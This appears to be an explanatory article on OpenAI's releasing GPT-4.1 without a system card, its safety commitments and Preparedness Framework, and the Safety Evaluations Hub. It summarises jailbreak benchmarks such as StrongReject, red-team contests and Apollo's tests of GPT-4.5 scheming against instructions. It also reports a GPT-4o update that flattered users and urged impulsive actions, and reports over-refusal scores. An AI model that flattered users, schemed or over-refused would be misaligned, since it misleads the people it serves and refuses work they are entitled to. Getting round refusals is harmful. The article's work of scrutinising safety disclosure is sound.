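# OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and its safety disclosure after GPT-4.1

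## System cards and what OpenAI had promised by April 2025

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a language model named GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a new model. The newsletter Obsolete reported the next day that OpenAI had told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would get no separate card. A frontier model is roughly one of the most capable models of its time. A month after the release, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety test scores for its models. The episode raises the questions of whether OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 and whether a page of scores can replace one.

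### What a system card contains

OpenAI wrote its first two system cards for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, an image generator. In June 2023, it explained the format to a US government agency in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). OpenAI argued that a card should usually cover the whole system, because a product's effects depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as on the model.

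OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 as a small, fast model, particularly good at coding, that works through a problem in text before answering. Although o3-mini was not a flagship model, its system card was more than thirty pages long (OpenAI, 2025).

Training data gets the least detail. OpenAI mentions publicly available data and datasets it built in-house, but gives no sizes and names no suppliers. It also describes its filters for personal information and for harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) had given slightly more detail, including the data's cut-off date (October 2023) and the name of one supplier, the photo library Shutterstock.

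The next tests cover forbidden content. OpenAI sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and an autograder (a model or program that scores answers automatically) checks each reply. The main score, not_unsafe, is the share of replies free of content that OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that refused every request would get a perfect not_unsafe score, so a companion score, not_overrefuse, measures the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, that the model answers. Jailbreak tests use prompts that people have designed to trick a model out of refusing. The hardest of these tests uses StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreak techniques. Its score, goodness@0.1, measures how safe the model stays against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt.

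| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests, not_unsafe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harder harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Standard set, not_overrefuse | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| XSTest (harmless but alarming prompts), not_overrefuse | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Public jailbreaks applied to the standard set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
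| Jailbreaks by human testers | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Four of these eight rows barely distinguish the models because all three score at or near the maximum, which testers call saturation. GPT-4o and the two newer models differ clearly in safety only on the harder requests and on StrongReject. An appendix breaks the results down further and includes a version of o3-mini without its final safety training. On the harder requests for exploitative sexual content, that version scored 0.52, against 0.93 for the released model, which shows how much of the good behaviour came from safety training. The card also includes unfavourable results. On BBQ, a test of whether social stereotypes sway a model's answers, o3-mini got 82% of the ambiguous questions right, compared with 88% for o1-mini and 97% for GPT-4o.

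Outside red teaming, in which people from other organisations try to make the model misbehave, is harder to summarise in a table. For o3-mini, testers saw unlabelled answers from three models side by side and judged which was safest. By their ratings, o3-mini beat GPT-4o 73% of the time and roughly tied with o1, a larger model. In a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, attacks on o3-mini succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, about as often as attacks on GPT-4o (4.0%) and nearly twice as often as attacks on o1 (1.9%). OpenAI states in the card that both exercises used a near-final version of o3-mini and that it judged the findings still held for the version it launched.

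### Severe risks and the decision to release

The longest part of the card deals with catastrophic risks, and here OpenAI follows a rulebook of its own, the Preparedness Framework. The company published the first version in December 2023, 27 pages built around what Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) called a matrix approach. OpenAI rates a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes the ability to help improve AI itself. It rates each model twice, before and after safeguards. Under this first version OpenAI could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could go on developing only those at High or below. (Version 2 came out on 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1.)

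OpenAI's staff run "indicator" tests whose results correspond roughly to the four levels, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and chooses a level. o3-mini scored Low on cybersecurity, having solved 21% of professional-level hacking challenges with twelve tries at each. It scored Medium on weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though OpenAI judged that it could not guide a novice through the laboratory work. It also scored Medium on persuasion. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on autonomy, mainly because of its skill at fixing real software faults. It solved 61% of the tasks in one standard set with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with a public set-up.

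OpenAI held the autonomy rating below High because o3-mini did badly on tests meant to resemble real AI research. It scored zero on one that involved reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers. But OpenAI suspected that this was largely because the model failed to call its tools correctly, which would make the score weak evidence that it lacked research ability. The company also warned that all its results are lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might improve performance. Outsiders can question the score on these grounds only because the card includes the test method and OpenAI's doubts.

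The card then gives an overall rating of Medium, which made the model fit for release. According to OpenAI (2024), the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on release, company leadership decides, and the board of directors oversees the process. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a committee of the board could also delay a major release. All of these groups are part of OpenAI, which also wrote the thresholds and ran most of the tests. The published card is the main way for people outside the company to check the reasoning.

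### What OpenAI had promised, and for which models

The earliest and broadest statement is in OpenAI's June 2023 comment, where the company called publishing a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy" a key part of its approach to accountability. It attached no condition about the systems' size, novelty or power.

The first formal commitments came a month later, when seven companies including OpenAI signed up to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under its sixth item, they agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover much the same topics as the o3-mini card: safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where it is responsible to disclose them), important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

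The words "within scope" narrow this promise considerably. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models they must exceed. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. On the first reading, any later model that is stronger overall than those listed is covered indefinitely. On the second, a company owes a report only when its new model is stronger overall than everything already available, including rivals' products. The commitments also don't define "significant".

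OpenAI went beyond the narrower reading in August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o card "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House", although by OpenAI's account GPT-4o only matched the older GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. Its gains were in other languages, images, sound, speed and price.

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI (2023) issued a statement on how it was carrying out the White House commitments. It repeated the June sentence almost word for word, including the phrase "new AI systems that we deploy", and again did not mention the frontier. Critics of the GPT-4.1 release, including Obsolete, later quoted the part about accountability against the company. Read literally, the sentence clearly covers GPT-4.1, but it describes what OpenAI was doing at the time and does not promise to continue.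 It is therefore more useful as evidence of what the company had led people to expect than as a pledge it could break.

The next formal commitments came in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen organisations, again including OpenAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These cover only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This bar is slightly lower than the White House one because it includes models that only equal the best, but the reporting duty is looser. The signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes publicly reporting the capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of models or systems. They also promised to be open about how they assess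 and manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

Obsolete wrote that at Seoul OpenAI had committed to testing frontier models before release and publishing the results alongside the launch. The companies did agree to assess risks before deployment, but the text of the commitments sets no date for publishing results. It also does not require a separate document on each model or rule out a shared web page.

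Neither set of commitments names anyone to decide whether a given model is in scope. Under the Seoul text, governments may help set risk thresholds "as appropriate", and companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking that they follow their own frameworks. The developer therefore decides which models count as frontier. OpenAI had already made that decision once, in February 2025, when it declared in the GPT-4.5 system card that the model was not a frontier model, though it still published a full card (OpenAI, 2025).

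The commitments were also voluntary, and neither text provides a penalty for ignoring them. In 2023, PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the White House document did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. So even if the commitments covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI risked only criticism under them if it published nothing.

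OpenAI's description of its practice had become narrower. In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI said that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems", whereas in 2023 it had referred to new systems in general. The day after GPT-4.1 came out, the company filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a G7 questionnaire on safety practices. There it wrote that it "typically" releases cards for significant new releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or "present novel net-new risks". The second condition covers some products that are not frontier models, while "typically" allows exceptions of any kind. The report's section on transparency ends with links to everything OpenAI had published in the format so far. The list has eleven system cards, including those for o3-mini and GPT-4.5, and one addendum, a shorter document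 that updates an earlier card, but nothing for GPT-4.1.

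## The release of GPT-4.1 and the argument that it was not a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 together with two smaller, cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first it offered them only through its API, the interface developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Some developers had already been using the main model for two weeks on the platform OpenRouter, where it was available anonymously under the codename Quasar. The programmer Simon Willison noted that an OpenAI employee let slip the codename during the launch video.

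*Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said that OpenAI's new models beat their GPT-4o counterparts "across the board" and had improved a great deal at coding and following instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a real code repository, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks and GPT-4o 33.2%. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks that would not run on its machines, and counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. GPT-4.1 also scored 72.0% on questions about long videos without subtitles, up from GPT-4o's 65.3%. It could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and cost 26% less for a typical request. OpenAI said these improvements made the models considerably better at powering agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user independently.

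OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1 with its other recent models, so readers can check roughly where it stood among them at release.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 52.9 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 38.3 |
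| OpenAI's own instruction test, hard prompts | 29.2 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 48.1 |

GPT-4.1 leads in only one of these rows, SWE-bench, and even that lead is doubtful. Scores on SWE-bench depend heavily on the tools a model gets, and OpenAI's system card for o3-mini had reported 61% with the company's internal tools. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI had left Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison, and that this model reportedly reached 70% on the same test. If "frontier" means the most capable models overall at the time, OpenAI had a good case that GPT-4.1 was not one.

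The announcement's appendix includes results for academic knowledge, coding, instruction following, long inputs, vision and the use of software functions, but none for safety. OpenAI's explanation to TechCrunch for the missing system card assumes that only frontier models get their own cards, which the company's record does not support.

Around noon the next day, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Obsolete reported that it had asked the company for comment on the departure of its head of preparedness shortly before. The launch of OpenAI's new flagship, o3, on 16 April is a simpler explanation for the timing than the newsletter's request, because the company needed the new rules in place by then. OpenAI (2025) described that launch and its system card as the first under version 2.

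Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tests for. Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, so OpenAI now assesses only whether a model reaches High or Critical. A system card for GPT-4.1 written under version 2 would therefore have been less detailed on severe risks than the one for o3-mini.

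### The first criticism and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI was already facing questions about its testing. On 11 April the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the new pace "reckless".

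A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then continued developing. OpenAI responded, according to The Decoder, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads the company's safety systems, said that automated tests had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This coverage does not tie the shortened schedule to GPT-4.1 in particular. But readers would normally consult a system card to settle the matter. The o3-mini card, for instance, stated which tests used a near-final version.

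Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, discussed GPT-4.1's missing system card alongside the Financial Times report and a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. In the latest departure, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his post as head of preparedness some weeks earlier, and the company had not announced it publicly. Lovely argued that publishing safety results alongside a launch was now common practice in the industry. He also accused OpenAI of inconsistency over deep research, a web-research tool that it had launched weeks before publishing a system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". Lovely noted that Google, too, had yet to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model on the market.

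Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was criticizing version 2, so the connection with GPT-4.1 is indirect. OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Version 2 mentions such fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI should do when it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Adler also said he was "overall happy" to see an update that nobody had strictly required.

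Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, criticised version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework for its focus on frontier models. She said OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of recent, powerful models, and that companies were releasing new models well before the documentation they had promised, or entirely without it (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Her objection does not depend on whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, because the label gives outsiders little assurance when the company that builds a model also decides what counts as frontier.

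### The reasons Heidecke gave in May

OpenAI gave a fuller defence only on 14 May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and opened the Safety Evaluations Hub. In a series of posts on X, Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text, images and sound) and no new way of using the model, and that it did not "surpass o3 in intelligence". He therefore described the safety considerations as "substantial" but different from those for frontier models, as quoted in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* (2025). McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quoted him as adding, in the same thread, that the model built on the safety work and protections developed for GPT-4o and performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations.

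Together these points make a reasonable argument, because a long report would add little if a model gives people no new capabilities and refuses harmful requests about as often as existing models. But Heidecke gave these reasons a month after OpenAI had decided against a system card, and some of them don't describe the situation on 14 April.

The comparison with o3 has the most obvious timing problem. When GPT-4.1 came out, o3 was two days from release, and outsiders could use an early version of it only inside deep research. OpenAI could compare the two models privately and may have done so. By May the comparison was fair, and it is evidence that the decision was low-risk, because OpenAI had found that o3 did not reach the High threshold for any of the dangers it tracked, and a less capable model probably would not either.

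However, if OpenAI exempted every model no more intelligent than its best one from needing a system card, most releases would be exempt, including several for which it did publish a card. Such a rule would also ignore price and speed, which affect risk too. In its *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), OpenAI judged deep research badly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow and used a lot of computing power, and wrote that someone planning such a campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster model. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 nano as its cheapest and fastest model ever. A model can therefore matter for safety without being the most intelligent one available, though this does not show that nano was dangerous.

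Heidecke was right that GPT-4.1 added no new modality, since GPT-4o already handled text, images and sound. But GPT-4.5 hadn't added one either, and OpenAI still published a system card for it. The nearest thing to a new way of using GPT-4.1 was its input limit, about eight times GPT-4o's. In April OpenAI published tests of whether the model could find and connect facts scattered through such long inputs. It published nothing on whether the model's refusals held up against long inputs designed to weaken them.

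Inherited safety work is a better argument for a short report than for no report. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o, and it wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that the newer model inherited many earlier protections. It still reran the tests and published the results. Retesting makes sense because new training can change how a model behaves even when the developer reuses its safety methods. OpenAI also had a shorter format for such cases, the system card addendum.

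Parity with GPT-4o is the only one of Heidecke's points that rests on new test results for GPT-4.1, and OpenAI first published those results on the hub in May. Developers who built products on the model in April did so without them. The claim also covers only OpenAI's standard safety evaluations, which mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and gives accurate, unbiased answers. They don't measure how much damage someone could do with a model once its refusals fail, which is the purpose of the tests under the Preparedness Framework.

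GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at coding, a skill OpenAI had treated as a sign of risk. In February, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for autonomy, citing in particular its performance on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on that test and might well have earned a Medium rating too. A Medium rating would not have blocked the release under OpenAI's rules at the time, but OpenAI published no such rating with the model.

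### GPT-4.5 and deep research

OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1. In the first version of the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI said that the model was not a frontier model. It explained that GPT-4.5 was its largest model yet but brought no "net-new frontier capabilities" and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the severe-risk tests.

The card was still a full one. OpenAI reported tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias, hacking and help with biological weapons, and rated the model's overall risk Medium. Two outside organisations, Apollo Research and METR, also contributed. Apollo tested whether the model would scheme against its instructions when given a strong goal, and judged the risk lower than for o1. METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own, had seven days with an earlier version and estimated that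 it could complete tasks of around 30 minutes half the time. In April, OpenAI's spokesperson appeared to rule out separate cards for non-frontier models, but the company had published one for this non-frontier model in February.

OpenAI soon dropped the statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reported that the line was missing from the updated system card linked in OpenAI's launch post. Lambert thought the line was wrong because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model ever available to the general public. The introduction on OpenAI's current web page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, also omits it. OpenAI seems to have given no public reason for the change.

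Then, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI counted GPT-4.5 among its frontier models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release, just as we've done for" GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's argument has a problem whether or not GPT-4.5 counts as a frontier model. If it does not, its system card shows that non-frontier models could get one. If it does, GPT-4.1 looks much closer to the frontier than OpenAI suggested, because the company was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the API on the grounds that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. The best reply is that GPT-4.5 was still ahead on science questions and hard instructions, and that a developer has good reason to look carefully at the largest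 model it has ever trained, since nobody knows in advance what the extra scale will bring. That would justify testing GPT-4.5 more thoroughly than GPT-4.1, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no card for GPT-4.1, since OpenAI had written a full one even for the small o3-mini.

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* (2025), but published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February. In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz called the launch without a card strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He also quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, who was sad to see neither a card nor even a brief discussion of red teaming.

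According to the card, OpenAI completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch, which was limited to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, and did more testing before widening access. If so, OpenAI only delayed telling the public about the tests. The delay still mattered because deep research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity, and it was on sale for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read about that rating.

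Lovely wrote that the card itself calls deep research a frontier model. The version now on OpenAI's website mentions frontier models only in general terms. The list in the post of 15 April is clearer evidence that OpenAI counted deep research among its frontier releases. Lovely's point still holds, because OpenAI did not publish the findings "with" the release.

### What version 2 covers

The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a broader test than the word "frontier". It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in an existing report on safeguards. The company gives four examples:

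- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3;
- any agent that substantially extends the frontier of what such systems can do, including important ones used only inside OpenAI;
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as major new features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is usually a smaller one trained on the output of a larger one.)

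A footnote narrows the last of these. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High threshold, the new version will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model.

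A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. For cybersecurity, it has to remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. For self-improvement, it has to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

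GPT-4.1 was probably out of scope under the general test, since it is unlikely to have done any of this when o3 did not. The best argument for including it is the example about incremental updates, because OpenAI advertised "major gains" in coding. But the increase has to be *unexpectedly* significant, and only OpenAI knows what it expected. Outsiders can't check whether the footnote applies either, because OpenAI did not disclose whether it had distilled GPT-4.1 from another model.

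OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 April, a day before version 2 of the framework, so strictly the first version still applied. That version made deployment depend on a model's risk rating, so on a literal reading GPT-4.1 needed one, though this did not mean OpenAI had to publish it. The ChatGPT release in May fell under version 2 as a new deployment of an existing model, but by then OpenAI had o3's results to support its view that the risk was low.

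### What version 2 promises to publish

The framework's rule on publication uses yet another term. OpenAI commits to releasing information about its results under the framework "for major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations for each of the three tracked dangers, the reasons for deploying, and any other decisive information about the model. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also release information about the safeguards. It may shorten or withhold details where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The framework does not define "major", set a deadline or require a system card. The accompanying post is clearer about timing, since it promises publication "with each frontier model release".

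GPT-4.1 was a major deployment in the ordinary sense of "major", at least from May 2025. OpenAI had offered it to all developers as the successor to GPT-4.5 in the API, and then made it available to ChatGPT's paying users. GPT-4.1 mini went to everyone, including free users who had reached their GPT-4o limit. The models stayed in ChatGPT for nine months, until 13 February 2026. OpenAI had announced their retirement that January and made no changes to the API at that time.

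Even so, the rule gave the public little to hold OpenAI to. The promise covers results under the framework, and OpenAI does not have to produce any for a model that is out of scope. The earlier decision about scope therefore matters most, and version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish or explain it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendations, but outsiders have no equivalent right. When OpenAI gave its reasons for GPT-4.1, it did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had ever considered the model.

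Other companies' rules have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The paper concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them, a problem that also applies to GPT-4.1.

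The White House voluntary commitments of 2023 covered GPT-4.1 if it is compared with the models available that July, because it was better than GPT-4o, which was itself about level with GPT-4 Turbo. They did not cover it if the comparison is with the best models on the day of its release, since o1 and others were stronger overall. The Seoul commitments of 2024 refer to the most advanced models, which suggests that they did not cover GPT-4.1, and they would not have required a separate system card anyway. On the readings most favourable to OpenAI, the company broke no formal commitment by releasing GPT-4.1 without a card, but it did depart from the practice it had described to the public in 2023 and from what it had done for GPT-4.5 in February.

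## The Safety Evaluations Hub at its launch in May 2025

OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub on Wednesday 14 May 2025, the day it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only in the API but "you all wanted it in chatgpt", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. User demand explains that release well enough, but not why OpenAI opened the hub the same day. Commentators soon connected the hub with the criticism the company had faced that spring.

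### The weeks before the launch

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI gave its early assessment that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seemed to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

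Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The hub's scores also come from automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy when the hub launched.

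Earlier on the day the hub opened, the broadcaster CNBC published a critical article, *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025). CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, and some of them described growing pressure to release products quickly at the expense of research and safety checks. The article listed the missing report on GPT-4.1 among its examples. It also criticised Google for its late safety report on Gemini 2.5. Google had published an incomplete model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April and added its results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, while OpenAI still had no report on GPT-4.1.

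CNBC also covered a dispute over o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in 2024. OpenAI had tested earlier versions of o1 for dangerous capabilities but had not repeated those tests on the released version. Heidecke told CNBC that the tested versions were near-final. He considered the later changes too minor to have significantly improved the model's intelligence or reasoning, so he thought OpenAI did not need to test it again. He acknowledged that the company had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly.

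Heidecke's argument is plausible for tests of a model's capabilities but would be weaker for tests of its behavior, because the GPT-4o update had just shown that a few modest changes can noticeably alter how a model behaves.

### What is known about OpenAI's motives

On the hub's main page, *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to make the safety of its systems easier to follow over time and to support efforts across the field to increase transparency. CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publishing the critical article, according to CNBC's report on the launch, which its sister station NBC Miami carried as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*. OpenAI therefore probably knew that an article was coming, though this does not show that it opened the hub in response.

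Commentators were more definite that the hub was a response to criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented it as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously. In *Safety evaluations hub*, a set of seminar slides at Seoul National University, 이 (2025) wrote that the hub's ostensible purpose was transparency but its real purpose was to deal with controversies over particular models. The slides list the hub as OpenAI's response to the sycophancy episode.

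OpenAI's wording gives this last inference some support. On 2 May, under the heading "Communicate more proactively", the company promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. Twelve days later it described the hub as part of a "company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety". The repeated phrase suggests that the hub was part of a wider change in how OpenAI communicated about its models after the withdrawn update. It is weak evidence that OpenAI built the hub because of the update, since the hub had no test for sycophancy, which a page meant mainly to address that problem would presumably have included.

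### The promise to update the hub

OpenAI contrasted the hub with system cards, which describe safety metrics at a model's launch. It wrote that the hub "allows us to share metrics on an ongoing basis". It also promised to "update the hub periodically".

OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically" but did not say that it would add every new model or how soon after a release the scores would appear, so even one update a year would arguably keep the promise. Press reports made the commitment sound somewhat firmer. Engadget reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* that the page "should be regularly updated". Wiggers (2025) wrote in TechCrunch's *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that OpenAI intended to update the hub with "major model updates". That phrase, which does not appear in the hub's own text, would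 let outsiders check whether the hub changed after a major model update, although OpenAI would still decide which updates are major.

OpenAI said that the hub's tests were a subset of those in its system cards, and that readers should consider the scores alongside the cards and its other safety documents, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Visitors could pick a test and compare various OpenAI models on it. At launch the hub had four groups of tests, all of them on text.

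### Forbidden content

The tests of forbidden content used the same two scores as the system cards, not_unsafe for harmful requests and not_overrefuse for harmless ones. For not_unsafe, the autograder checked each reply against OpenAI's policy and its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A score of 0.99 means about one harmful request in a hundred drew a forbidden answer. The score doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary users mostly don't make such requests.

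By May 2025, OpenAI's models no longer differed much on the standard set. eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025), which summarised the scores five days after the launch, reported that most models had a not_unsafe score of 0.99. Two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and the older GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly lower. The models differed more on harmless requests, where o3-mini scored highest at 0.80 and the others scored between 0.65 and 0.79.

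OpenAI also used a harder "challenge" set, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.86, and broke the results down by type of content. Such a breakdown can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, for instance, o3 and o1 both scored 0.92 overall on the harder set, but o3 scored lower than o1 on threatening hate speech (0.82 against 0.91) and higher on instructions for self-harm (a perfect score against 0.85).

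### Jailbreaks

The hub had two jailbreak tests, and GPT-4.1's results on them look contradictory. It scored 0.96 on one and 0.23 on the other.

GPT-4.1 got the higher score on a collection of jailbreaks written by human testers. OpenAI runs the whole collection and reports the share of replies that stay safe. The model faced stored prompts, and nobody adapted an attack to its answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) nevertheless described the score as the result when real people tried to get around the safety rules. Scores across the hub ran from 0.90 to 1.00.

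The lower score comes from StrongReject, a benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Souly and colleagues built it because they thought other researchers exaggerated how well jailbreaks work. One earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, GPT-4's answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their dataset has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Leading models refused all of them when asked directly. A person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, which makes the replies easy to grade. Testers rewrite each request using many jailbreak techniques.

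In the original version, a language model grades how useful each reply would be to an attacker. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, the grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1, and averages them. A rambling answer with no usable information therefore counts as a failed attack even though the tested model did not refuse.

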